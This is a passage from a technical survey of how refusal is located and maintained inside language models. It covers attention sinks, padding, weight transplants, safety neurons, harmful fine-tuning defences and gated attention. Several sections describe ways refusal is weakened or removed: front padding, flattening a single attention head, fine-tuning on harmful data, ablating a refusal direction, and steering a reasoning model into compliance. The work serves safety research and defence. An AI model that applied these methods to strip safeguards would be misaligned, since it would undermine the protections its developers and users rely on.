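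Such a shift need not be harmful. With the added punctuation, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 41.8% to 42.1% on one set of mathematics problems and from 7.9% to 9.9% on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the second gain is less than one extra correct answer per run. Shi and colleagues also obtained gains without adding any tokens, by pushing near-zero activations in the first MLP further from zero. This suggests that the benefit comes from changed activations rather than from the redistribution of attention. They did not test refusal, and nobody has shown that padding shifts Llama 3.1 8B away from it.

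The shared-shift explanation predicts that the padding has value vectors long enough to matter despite low attention, while the sink explanation predicts short value vectors and high attention. Both effects could occur in the same model, with a shift in the first layer and sinks in later ones.

### Changed positions and unfamiliar input

Padding at the front also moves the request to later positions, but this is an unlikely cause in Llama models. They rotate queries and keys so that position affects an attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. Padding moves every token in the request by the same amount, so the distances within the request stay the same. At most, it increases the distance between BOS and the request. When Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key a randomly chosen later position, the share of heads with a first-token sink in Llama 3.2 3B fell only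 from 92% to 91%.

Large gaps within a problem can hurt performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between the information needed to solve a problem and the question, and masked it from attention so that only the positions changed. Llama 3.1 8B lost 15.5 to 21.1 points on MMLU with gaps of 7,500 tokens or more. Those gaps were almost 60 times as long as the largest padding, and they separated parts of the problem that the model had to use together.

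The remaining possible explanation is that visible padding is unfamiliar to the model, because the mask normally hides it during training. That could explain the broken text from Llama 2. It could also explain the loss of refusal, if refusal transfers to unfamiliar input less well than the ability to answer does. But this explanation is vague. It does not predict which models will fail or explain why Gemma's text quality held up. Unfamiliar input could cause these failures through extra sinks or a shared shift.

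### Controls that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could start with a model in which 128 padding tokens before BOS weaken refusal, then change one property of the padding at a time. For each explanation, the table shows whether refusal should recover after each change if that explanation alone accounts for the weakening.

| Change | Dilution | Extra sinks | Shared shift | Changed positions | Unfamiliar token |
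|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use copies of a common word | No | No | Depends on the word | No | Yes |
| Use varied ordinary text | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Make only the second padding token different | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Remove the padding but keep the later position numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The third change is the most informative test of the sink explanation. It keeps 127 of the 128 padding tokens, but the results of Kiya and colleagues suggest that the tokens after the different one would mostly stop being sinks. The experimenter would need to check this in the model being tested, since the effect of a different token varied between models.

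Existing comparisons of repeated and varied filler show why the first two changes are necessary. Liu found that Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same length of blank space. About 2,000 tokens of blank space did not cause this large drop. Yona and colleagues found that sinks formed after a similar number of repetitions in other models, but Liu did not check whether the blank tokens had become sinks.

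The choice of repeated token can matter too. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) tested diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. In the chat version of LLaDA, extra copies of the token that marks a hidden word lowered performance by up to 27 points, compared with 10 for repeated dots. The two tokens had largely similar effects in another model, Dream.

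The fourth change needs care because an unusual gap in positions can itself cause errors. In Liu's retrieval task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler while keeping their positions lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, but leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. A gap of 128 positions is much smaller, but if refusal fell, the experimenter still could not assume that visible padding works the same way.

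A more direct test would block the extra sinks inside the model. Yona and colleagues blocked such sinks by copying the sink-creating MLP unit's activation at the second token, where it is normally low, to all later positions. The edit hardly changed scores on standard benchmarks. If the prompt began with padding, however, the second token would itself be a sink, so the replacement value would have to come from an unpadded prompt.

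In every condition, the experimenter should record attention to the padding, the length of the padding's value vectors, and the projection of the last template token on a refusal direction computed from unpadded prompts. Keeping that direction fixed would reveal a shift common to harmful and harmless prompts. The experimenter should also put the same padding before harmless requests, to check whether the model has lost only refusal or can no longer follow instructions reliably.

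## What safety training changes in the weights

A chat model's refusals depend on particular heads, MLPs and token positions, but these are not necessarily the parts that safety training changed. A head could be essential to refusal even if safety training barely changed its weights.

Researchers use three methods to locate the effects of safety training in a model. Ablation disables part of the trained model and measures how much refusal remains. Transplanting copies some of the trained weights into the model as it was before safety training and measures how much refusal appears. The third method compares the two models to find weights or activations that differ.

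A toy model shows why these methods can disagree. Suppose the strength of refusal is a × m, where a is how strongly attention passes on evidence of harm and m is how strongly the MLPs turn that evidence into refusal. Suppose also that safety training raises a from 1 to 1.2 and m from 0.5 to 3.

| Model | a | m | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After safety training | 1.2 | 3 | 3.6 |
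| After, with attention ablated | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| After, with MLPs ablated | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Before, with trained attention | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Before, with trained MLPs | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |

Nearly all of the change from safety training is in the MLPs. Transplanting the MLPs alone raises refusal by 2.5, while transplanting attention alone raises it by 0.1. Transplanting both raises it by 3.1, which is more than the sum of the separate effects. Ablation makes attention and the MLPs look equally important because refusal needs both.

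Each method has limits. An ablated part can look unimportant because other parts compensate for its loss, which *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* acknowledges about its own ablations. Ablation can also produce confused replies instead of compliance. As *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ablated more heads in a Qwen model, the model's replies to a request about hacking increasingly began "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by", which a count of refusal phrases would record as refusal. A transplanted part may have no effect without other changes that it depends on. A direct comparison finds every change, including those unrelated to safety.

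### Transplanting attention and MLP weights

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, August 2026) reports experiments on two pairs of models. In each pair, the researchers copied weights from the safety-trained model into its partner. One pair was the reasoning model R1-7B and a version of it trained on about 15,000 safety examples. The other was Llama 3.1 8B and a safety-trained relative. They kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered, so copying all the trained weights should produce a refusal every time. The table shows the number of refusals after copying only the trained attention weights or only the trained MLP weights.

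| Prompts | R1-7B, attention | R1-7B, MLPs | Llama 3.1 8B, attention | Llama 3.1 8B, MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt (30) | 5 | 19 | 5 | 21 |
| SGXSTest (30) | 2 | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| AdvBench (30) | 10 | 27 | 0 | 17 |
| Larger set (100) | 8 | 61 | – | – |

Replacing MLP weights recovered at least 2.7 times as many refusals as replacing attention weights in every comparison. Part of the gap may come from replacing more of the network, since MLPs have about seven times as many weights as attention in R1-7B and about four times as many in Llama 3.1 8B. On the larger set, MLP and attention weights contributed about equally per weight. The Llama comparison may also include more than safety training, because the safety-trained model descends from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, while its listed counterpart is the base model.

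On the larger set, the attention and MLP transplants produced at most 69 refusals between them. Refusing the other 31 or more prompts presumably requires both kinds of trained weights together, or changes elsewhere, such as in the normalisation weights.

Zong and colleagues also transplanted MLPs in blocks of four layers. The Llama pair gives the clearest evidence that the blocks' effects are not additive. On TwinPrompt, the eight blocks produced 3 refusals in total when transplanted one at a time, but 21 when transplanted together. Adding a block sometimes reduced refusals. In R1-7B, refusals on the larger set rose from 13 to 64 as they added six blocks, then fell to 61 with the seventh. That drop is too small to mean much for 100 prompts, particularly as the search chose the best result at each step.

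Small margins weaken the evidence for a special location. The block covering layers 8–11, counting from zero, was the first choice in all six searches, but by only one refusal in four of them and on a tie-break in the other two. On the larger set, it produced 13 refusals by itself, compared with 11 for layers 20–23.

Transplanting the trained MLPs also made the model refuse some harmless prompts. Of 100 harmless prompts that the safety-trained version of R1-7B had wrongly refused, the model with trained MLPs refused 33, and the model with trained attention refused 2.

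### Disabling a single attention head

An earlier ablation study seems to point to attention instead. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that disabling one of the 1,024 heads in the chat version of Llama 2 7B raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 4% to 64%. The researchers chose that head separately for each request, but disabling the same head for every request worked almost as well, raising the share by 58 and 63 percentage points on two sets of requests. Head 26 in layer 2 was the most important, and most other heads had a negligible effect.

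The result depends on how a head is disabled. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the head's query or key matrix by a tiny number, which pushes every attention score towards zero, so the softmax gives each available token the same weight. They also silenced heads by shrinking the value matrix. Doing this to one to five heads, chosen for a whole set of requests, changed the share of harmful answers by at most 3 percentage points.

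Removing a dormant head changes little because it was adding almost nothing, but flattening its attention takes away its sink, as in the earlier three-token example. The head then adds a mixture of everything in the prompt at every position.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract crucial information, which a head with flat attention cannot do. But a silenced head cannot pass on that information either, so if refusal depended on it, silencing the head should also have weakened refusal, unless other heads compensated. The flattened head may instead disrupt refusal through what it adds, much as Yin and colleagues made models comply by pushing the outputs of early heads away from refusal. The comparison between silencing and flattening is inconclusive because the two methods rank heads differently and their top-ten lists hardly overlap. Silencing and flattening the same head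 would settle the question.

Zhou and colleagues also put the base model's attention weights back into the chat model, which stayed almost as safe. This hybrid is nearly the same as an MLP transplant, since both combine attention from before safety training with MLPs from after it. The studies therefore broadly agree, although Zong and colleagues' hybrid lost more of its refusals. Flattening one head's attention can remove most refusals in Llama 2 7B, even though restoring all of the base model's attention weights removes few.

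### Safety neurons and other changes in the MLPs

*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the change inside the MLPs, where it defines a neuron as one of the numbers in the middle step. The researchers trained chat models to prefer harmless replies, then compared each neuron's activation before and after this training as the models processed the same replies. A neuron's change score is the square root of the average squared difference across tokens. If its activation differs by 1, 3 and 1 at three tokens, the score is √(11/3), or about 1.9.

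They then generated replies with the model from before safety training, replacing the activations of the highest-scoring neurons at every token with those of the safety-trained model. Doing this for about 20,000 neurons, or 3–6% of the total, recovered more than 90% of the safety improvement. Replacing the activations of the same number of random neurons, spread across the layers in the same way, had no effect. Recovery was lower on HarmBench, where the paper's scores imply 71–82%.

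Chen and colleagues trained only a scaling factor for each MLP activation and left the attention weights unchanged, so their study cannot show that safety training favours MLPs over attention. It does show that a small share of neurons can account for most of the safety effect. Many of the same neurons also mattered for helpfulness but needed different activations for it, which may explain why training for either safety or helpfulness can harm the other.

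Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, proposed how such a small change could work. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combined a task with material to apply it to. Whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "bike" but not with "bomb". Safety training made small changes to the MLP weights that acted mainly on unsafe inputs, moving their activations towards the weights' null space (the directions that a matrix maps to zero). Jailbreaks produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, so the changes did not act on them. The researchers found support for this account in Llama models, but Yin and colleagues later found that much of a model's internal evidence that a request is harmful can survive a jailbreak.

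Comparing weights directly has not revealed a separate region for safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of five base models from those of their aligned versions to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then trained the aligned models further, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. This part increased both mathematics performance and harmfulness more than an equally large part along random directions did. When they trained on a mixture of both and removed those directions from the update, mathematics performance and harmfulness fell together. The largest changes therefore seem to mark directions that strongly affect behaviour in general. This test could miss a small change that matters only for safety.

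Methods that score individual weights or neurons also give unstable results. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, ran several such methods, each on ten sets of harmful prompts. They measured overlap by dividing the number of weights or neurons selected in all ten runs by the number selected in at least one. The overlap was 28–72%, but only 14–37% after they removed the parts that also mattered for ordinary requests. This measure is strict, since even if each run independently missed only 5% of a common core and selected nothing else, the overlap would be 60%. But the drop suggests that much of the stable part is not specific to safety. They also could not reproduce an earlier method for finding safety layers, which is another reason to be cautious about layers 8–11.

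### Existing heads, changed MLPs

The toy model suggests how refusal could depend on a single head even though transplanting attention weights transfers so little of it. During pretraining, a model learns to tell what a text is about because this helps it predict the next word. Some heads may therefore detect evidence of harm before any safety training. Safety training would then mostly change what the MLPs do with that evidence. Ablating these heads would remove the evidence, but transplanting them into the model from before safety training would add little because it already has similar heads.

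Weng and colleagues compared base and chat models and found that training made the MLPs promote refusal more strongly without making harm easier to detect, which fits this account. Zhou and colleagues also found that Llama 2 7B's chat version and Vicuna 7B, which share a base model, have many of the same safety heads. But training also changes attention. In the LongGuard study, training a guard model strengthened heads that could already find harmful passages, and the attention transplants in *Localizing Safety Alignment* produced a few refusals by themselves.

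Nobody seems to have tested the two halves of this account together. An experimenter could combine attention from before safety training with MLPs from after it, then disable the heads in this hybrid that matter most for refusal in the fully trained model. If the hybrid stops refusing, heads that existed before safety training are supplying what the trained MLPs need. Removing the heads' output, as well as flattening their attention in a separate run, would check that refusal isn't lost because of something the flattened heads add.

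### Surgery and attention to the sink

If attention heads learned in pretraining provide the signal that a request is harmful, later fine-tuning might weaken refusal by changing how those heads use attention sinks. *Surgery* (February 2026) examines this possibility in the case where a company lets customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data. A small share of harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training.

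Liu and colleagues turn the comparison described earlier, between harmful answers and refusals, into a number for each head. If α is the average attention that all other tokens give to the sink, the head's sink divergence is

d = α(harmful prompt with a harmful answer) − α(harmful prompt with a refusal).

If a head gives the sink 62% of its attention with the harmful answer and 55% with the refusal, d is 0.07.

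With an existing defence called Lisa, raising the harmful share of Llama 3 8B's training data from 0 to 50% moved some heads from negative to positive. The number of positive heads rose from 553 to 580 out of 1,024, a small net change of under 3% of heads. Harmful replies rose from 14.8% to 20.1% as the harmful share went from 10% to 40%. These results compare models trained on different data, so they do not show when heads change sign during a single training run.

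Surgery adds a penalty for positive divergence to the ordinary training loss:

loss = task loss + λ × average over heads of max(0, d).

For four heads with divergences of 0.04, 0.02, −0.03 and −0.05, the average is 0.015 because negative values count as zero. With the usual λ of 300, the penalty is 4.5, and training can reduce it only by lowering the two positive values. Each training step computes the task loss on a batch of the customer's data and the penalty on batches of harmful answers and refusals.

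The table shows results after training on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest mathematics problems from GSM8K. In the last row, the researchers applied the same kind of penalty to differences in the size of each head's activations instead of its attention to the sink.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, harmful replies | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B, harmful replies | Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
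| No defence | 27.6% | 64.7% | 27.3% | 77.0% |
| Best earlier defence | 14.8% | 69.5% | 9.5% | 80.4% |
| Surgery | 8.9% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 77.1% |
| Penalty on activation size | 9.4% | 69.3% | 11.6% | 81.0% |

Surgery also reduced harmful replies from 27.3% to 11.3% in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, compared with 17.2% for the best earlier defence. It also worked on other benchmarks of harmful requests, including HarmBench, where 9.5% of replies were harmful, compared with 28.8% without a defence. Raising the harmful share of the data from 5% to 20% hardly affected its performance. However, raising the strength of the penalty, λ, from 300 to 500 increased harmful replies in the Qwen model to 22.2%.

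Liu and colleagues argue that heads with positive divergence help cause the loss of safety, but their results do not establish this. The experiment that switched heads off is inconclusive, given the contradictory descriptions mentioned earlier. Penalizing positive divergence during training did protect refusal, but such training can change much else in the network. The penalty on activation size did almost as well in Llama 3 8B, even though the two measures gave opposite signs for half the heads. In Gemma, the activation-size penalty allowed more harmful replies but preserved more accuracy.

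After training with Surgery's penalty, more than 96% of heads had shifted towards negative divergence, whereas about half the heads in the original aligned model, which refuses harmful requests, are positive. Surgery therefore does not simply restore the pattern of a safe model, and positive divergence is not harmful in itself. The measure may also partly reflect length, because refusals are usually shorter than harmful answers and the sink's share of attention depends on how many other tokens receive attention. On this evidence, sink divergence tracks the loss of safety and is a useful training target, but there is no good reason to think that sinks cause the loss of safety.

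A more informative experiment would use the same penalty to push divergence in the positive direction. If this protected refusal equally well, the benefit would come from keeping harmful answers and refusals distinct inside the model, and the direction of the change in sink attention would not matter.

### Refusal as a narrow habit

Another explanation for why refusal is easy to lose is that models learn it from repetitive text. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, found that only 4.8% of word pairs were distinct in the replies of one safety dataset, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. When they raised the share of safety examples in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's training data from 0 to 40%, its rate of false refusals rose from 63% to 84%. The 63% rate is surprisingly high for a model trained without safety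 examples, so the trend is more informative than the exact rates. As the safety share rose, variation in the residual stream also became concentrated in fewer directions.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that safety training produces a narrow mode of output that is only loosely connected to the meaning of the request. Half of Llama 3 8B's replies to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among its replies to ordinary instructions appeared in only about 1% of them.

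One experiment tested whether models learn refusals like any other fixed text by training a model to answer harmful requests with either a standard refusal or an unrelated sentence. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also produced them for new harmful requests. It never matched replies written individually for each request as closely, though this is partly because varied text is harder to reproduce word for word.

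They also measured the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that training would make to the weights. For the output layer, the gradient's size was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence and 7.3 for replies written for each request. Training on a fixed refusal would therefore change the weights much more than training on replies written for each request, probably because the model initially assigns the fixed refusal a lower probability. The measurement used only four prompts, and the replies differed in length.

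If a narrow habit is easier to overwrite, a model trained on varied replies that explain why a request is harmful should retain more of its safety training after later training. Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions, then on another 10,000 harmless ones. The table shows the share of harmful replies on AdvBench before and after the second stage.

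| Replies used for harmful instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 49.3% → 74.8% | 23.9% → 86.5% | 41.9% → 79.8% |
| Explanations written for each request | 28.8% → 58.7% | 10.5% → 70.1% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

The models trained on explanations were safer at both stages than those trained on fixed refusals, but they did not always lose less safety. Harmful replies rose by 30 points with explanations and 26 with fixed refusals in Qwen, by 60 and 63 points in Mistral, and by 26 and 38 points in Llama. Only Llama shows clearly better retention, so much of the final advantage in Qwen and Mistral comes from starting out safer.

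Explanations can also sound safer than they are, so Zhang and colleagues checked how often the Llama model's replies contained usable harmful detail. On this measure, the form of the reply made only a small difference. The rate was 20.8% with explanations and 23.5% with fixed refusals, compared with 27.5% for a base model without safety training.

The changes in the MLPs are compatible with the narrow-habit account. A model that gives nearly the same reply to every harmful request only needs to detect harm and add a similar push towards refusal each time, which a small set of neurons could do. Later training on harmless data doesn't reward this push, so changes made for other purposes can weaken it. But safety training also eroded in the three models trained on explanations, which all gave harmful replies to most AdvBench requests after the second stage. Replacing formulaic refusals is therefore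 not enough to make safety training last.

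## Architectures that remove or replace the sink

Surgery leaves the attention calculation unchanged and only trains heads to use the sink differently. A developer who trains a model from scratch can change the calculation so that a head doesn't need a sink to do nothing (a no-op). *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) gave an early practical reason to do so. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so a head learning a no-op keeps pushing its scores further apart. The resulting extreme activations make it hard to store the model's numbers at low precision.

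To compare the designs, suppose a head can attend to three tokens, none of them relevant. Each has a score of −1, and their value vectors average (1, 1). Without a sink, softmax gives each token a weight of one third, so the head adds (1, 1) when it should add almost nothing.

### An extra term in the denominator

In 2023, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of softmax:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)).

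The weights now sum to less than 1. In the small case, the three exponentials sum to 1.10, so the tokens get 1.10 / 2.10, or 52% of the attention, and the head adds (0.52, 0.52). Training can shrink this output by lowering the scores. When all three scores are −5, the tokens get 2% between them, and the head adds (0.02, 0.02). The other 98% goes to the constant 1, which has no value vector, so it adds nothing. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Attention to Activation* that this constant is equivalent to a sink whose key has a dot product of zero with every query.

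Kaul and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models with about 130 million parameters that differed only in this term. The first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%, with no loss of performance. But unusually large activations remained, which the researchers traced mainly to Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights during training.

A more flexible version replaces the 1 with a term that each head learns for itself:

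αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)).

Setting b to 0 gives Miller's formula. With b = 4, the extra term is 54.6, so the three tokens together get 2% of the attention even with their original scores of −1. OpenAI uses this design in its open reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the learned term lets a head "pay no attention to any tokens".

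The learned term also changes what happens with repeated tokens. Under ordinary softmax, a head's result is the same value vector v at every copy. With the extra term, the result at the k-th copy is

v × k exp(s) / (exp(b) + k exp(s)).

If s = b, the first three copies get v/2, 2v/3 and 3v/4, so the model can distinguish them. This fits an observation by Fu and colleagues in *Attention Needs to Focus* that Llama 2 loses its sink when the input is a single repeated word, but gpt-oss keeps one. Unmasked padding may therefore be less likely to turn into many identical sinks in gpt-oss. The observation also suggests that a learned term does not necessarily eliminate ordinary sinks in a large model, although a similar change eliminated them in Gu and colleagues' small models.

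### A gate on the head's output

Gated attention, which Fesser and colleagues tested in vision models, leaves softmax alone and scales the head's result:

head′ᵢ = σ(W xᵢ) ⊙ headᵢ,

where xᵢ is the normalised residual-stream vector at the current position, W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function, and ⊙ multiplies component by component. In the small case, the head still gives all its attention to the three tokens and computes (1, 1), but a gate value of 0.02 reduces this to (0.02, 0.02).

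Attention maps are even less reliable in a gated model, because a head can give most of its attention to a harmful word and still add nothing if its gate is closed. Any search for heads that detect harm therefore has to take the gate into account.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters.

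| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| On the output, one value per component | 0.12 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| On the output, one value per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors | 0.22 | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| On the output, same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
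| On the output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The results support the no-op explanation of sinks. A gate that cannot go below 0.5 cannot switch a head off, and it leaves the sink almost intact. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token the head attends to, so it cannot switch the head off at one position while keeping the same token available at another. The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate that depends on the current position.

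Most of Qiu's team works on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Alibaba later used gated attention in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. Both models combine it with recurrent layers, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using softmax attention.

### Elastic-Softmax and register tokens

Fu and colleagues' Elastic-Softmax applies ordinary softmax and then subtracts a threshold from each weight:

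αᵢⱼ = ReLU(softmax(sᵢⱼ) + τ / i).

Here i is the number of tokens the head can attend to, and τ is a number that each head learns, starting at −1. With τ = −1, the formula subtracts the average weight from each weight, so only tokens with above-average weights still contribute. In the small case, every weight equals the average, so the head adds (0, 0).

This rule gives the same result whether nothing in the text is relevant or everything is equally relevant. Three tokens with scores of 10 would also give (0, 0). The extra term in the denominator avoids this problem because it compares the scores with a fixed level as well as with one another.

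In a small-scale comparison, Elastic-Softmax reduced the first token's share of attention from 5.5% to 0.2%, while the loss rose slightly, from 2.62 to 2.64. Starting τ at 0 left the share at 4.2%, possibly because the model had already formed a sink early in training. The largest model Fu and colleagues trained had 760 million parameters, and no major chat model appears to use the method.

Developers can also keep the sink but give it a dedicated token, like the registers in DINOv2. In language models, registers usually stand at the start of the sequence, and Su and colleagues list such learned prefix tokens among the established ways of using sinks. In the small case, a register with a score of 4 and a value vector of zero has the same effect as a learned term with b = 4, but a register's score can also vary by query and its value vector can be nonzero. BOS already serves as a register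 in many chat models, although it was not introduced for that purpose. A register at the start, such as BOS, cannot carry information about the request, but one placed after the request, such as Yang and colleagues' trained token, could.

All these designs work best when used from the start of training. Su and colleagues list finding lightweight ways to adapt trained models as an open problem. Edits that target the cause of a sink in one model may not carry over to others. For example, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* reports that setting the query biases to zero cut attention to the first position from 56% to 25%, but many models with sinks have no query biases.

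### Stray writes and long text

An idle head might still add a little along the refusal direction r, which could blur the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to BOS, whose value vector has a projection of −0.1 on r, and 5% to ordinary tokens with an average projection of 1. It adds −0.095 + 0.05 = −0.045 along r. If a learned term replaces BOS and takes the same 95% without adding to the output, the head adds 0.05, which is slightly larger in magnitude. The BOS contribution was the same in every prompt, so the model could adjust to it during training. The contribution from ordinary tokens varies with the text, and a learned term reduces it only if it takes more of the attention than BOS did.

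That leakage also grows with the length of the text. The table shows the small case with more irrelevant tokens and the same scores. Each cell gives the head's output as a share of the tokens' average value vector.

| Design | 3 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant of 1, with token scores of −5 | 2% | 87% | 99% |
| Learned term with b = 4 | 2% | 87% | 99% |
| Gate value of 0.02 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
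| Elastic-Softmax with τ = −1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An extra term in the denominator is fixed, so enough irrelevant tokens can outweigh it, just as they can outweigh an ordinary sink. Raising b to about 13 would keep the output at 2% with 30,000 tokens, but the head would then miss relevant tokens unless their scores were also very high. A gate avoids this trade-off because its value does not depend directly on how many tokens the head can attend to. Gated attention should therefore reduce stray writes the most in long texts, provided the gates still close there.

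A gated model would also help explain why flattening one head's attention removed most refusals in Llama 2 7B. If refusals were lost because of what the flattened head added, a closed gate would block most of that output, and flattening should remove far fewer refusals.

### Competition with harmful words

A better way to switch a head off does not prevent its attention from being diluted when it should be active. In the earlier dilution example, a head gives a score of 4 to each of 20 harmful tokens, 8 to a sink, and 0 to each filler token. The table shows how each design would divide the head's attention with the gate fully open.

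| Design | Harmful share, no filler | Harmful share, 30,000 filler tokens | Filler share, 30,000 filler tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token sink | 27% | 3.2% | 88% |
| Learned term with b = 8 | 27% | 3.2% | 88% |
| Constant of 1 | 99.9% | 3.5% | 96% |
| Gate, no sink | 100% | 3.5% | 96% |
| Elastic-Softmax with τ = −1, no sink | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |

A learned term of the same size as the sink makes no difference, and a constant of 1 or a gate helps only in short prompts, as removing the sink did. A gate cannot separate the harmful words from the filler because it acts after the head has mixed their value vectors. Elastic-Softmax removes the filler from the mixture, but the harmful words still contribute at only 3.4% of full strength. When the prompt has no filler, Elastic-Softmax reduces the head's output to zero because all the harmful words have the same score.

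Results on long texts are consistent with this arithmetic. Qiu and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and combining information in long texts. After training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8% at that length and the ordinary model 79.5%. The researchers then stretched the models' position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens without further training. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model's score fell to 72.9% and the ordinary model's to 37.9%. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8% and the ordinary model 31.7%.

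If gating prevented dilution, it should also have made a clear difference before the position encoding changed. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that ordinary models rely on sinks to regulate attention, and that the sinks work poorly with the altered encoding. Gating might therefore help a chat model refuse after a developer extends its context this way, but it would probably help little at the lengths the model was trained on.

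### Would refusal move to the template tokens?

The number of broadcast-like sinks rose in Fesser and colleagues' vision models when gating removed the need for no-op sinks. If the same happened in a chat model, the template tokens after the request would be natural places for shared content. Refusal might then depend even more on a few positions, and removing or altering the template could disrupt it more.

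No published study appears to compare refusal, or its decline with added filler, in otherwise identical models with and without a gate or learned term. There is one relevant measurement from gpt-oss-20b. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how many directions the residual stream effectively uses at the template token where the model is about to respond. The measure is the participation ratio,

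(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one direction. Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10, while ten directions of which one has nearly all the variance give a ratio close to 1.

| Model | Participation ratio | After giving every component equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 14.7 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 | 13.5 |

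The template token in gpt-oss-20b is about as narrow as in the models with ordinary softmax by either measure. This is evidence against a learned term drastically changing this position, but the models differ in so many ways that this comparison couldn't detect a moderate effect. A participation ratio also doesn't measure how much the heads attend to the token or what they get from it.

gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, so the template token does not settle whether it will refuse. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all 7 requests. When the argument was that a harmful request was acceptable, the model complied with 6 out of 10, and with 5 out of 10 in a repeat of the test. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found more generally that reasoning models refuse through both their written reasoning and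 their residual stream. A weak response to steering in gpt-oss could therefore come from its reasoning rather than its attention.

When Weng and colleagues copied attention outputs from harmful prompts into harmless ones, refusals rose in three models but not in Qwen3.5 9B, which is gated. Gating may change how attention contributes to refusal, but the model's recurrent layers could equally be responsible, since information about the request can also pass through them.

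### Refusal without softmax attention

Models that do not use softmax at all provide indirect evidence about whether refusal needs a sink. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model. Instead of attending to earlier tokens, it keeps a running state h and updates it at each token:

hₜ = exp(Δₜ A) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ.

When the step size Δₜ is near zero, the old state stays almost unchanged and the new token adds almost nothing, so the model has a built-in way to ignore it.

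Bosco and Srinivasan took a refusal direction from a Llama model and rotated it into Falcon-Mamba's activation space. Removing the rotated direction made Falcon-Mamba answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, while removing a random direction had a much smaller effect. The result was weaker in RWKV-6, a different kind of recurrent model. Refusal can therefore depend on a similar direction in a model without an attention sink, though a transformer with a sink may still rely on the sink to refuse.

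The step size held information about harm. On prompts matched for length and wording, a simple classifier that used the step size ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 95% of the time, compared with 79% for a classifier that used Bₜ, which selects what enters the state. The gates in a gated transformer might carry similar information, which a probe of only the heads' attention would miss.

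### The guard model built on gpt-oss

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B, which is built on a model with learned sink terms, was the most stable guard model in the LongGuard study. The sink terms might explain its stability, but there are at least three other possible explanations.
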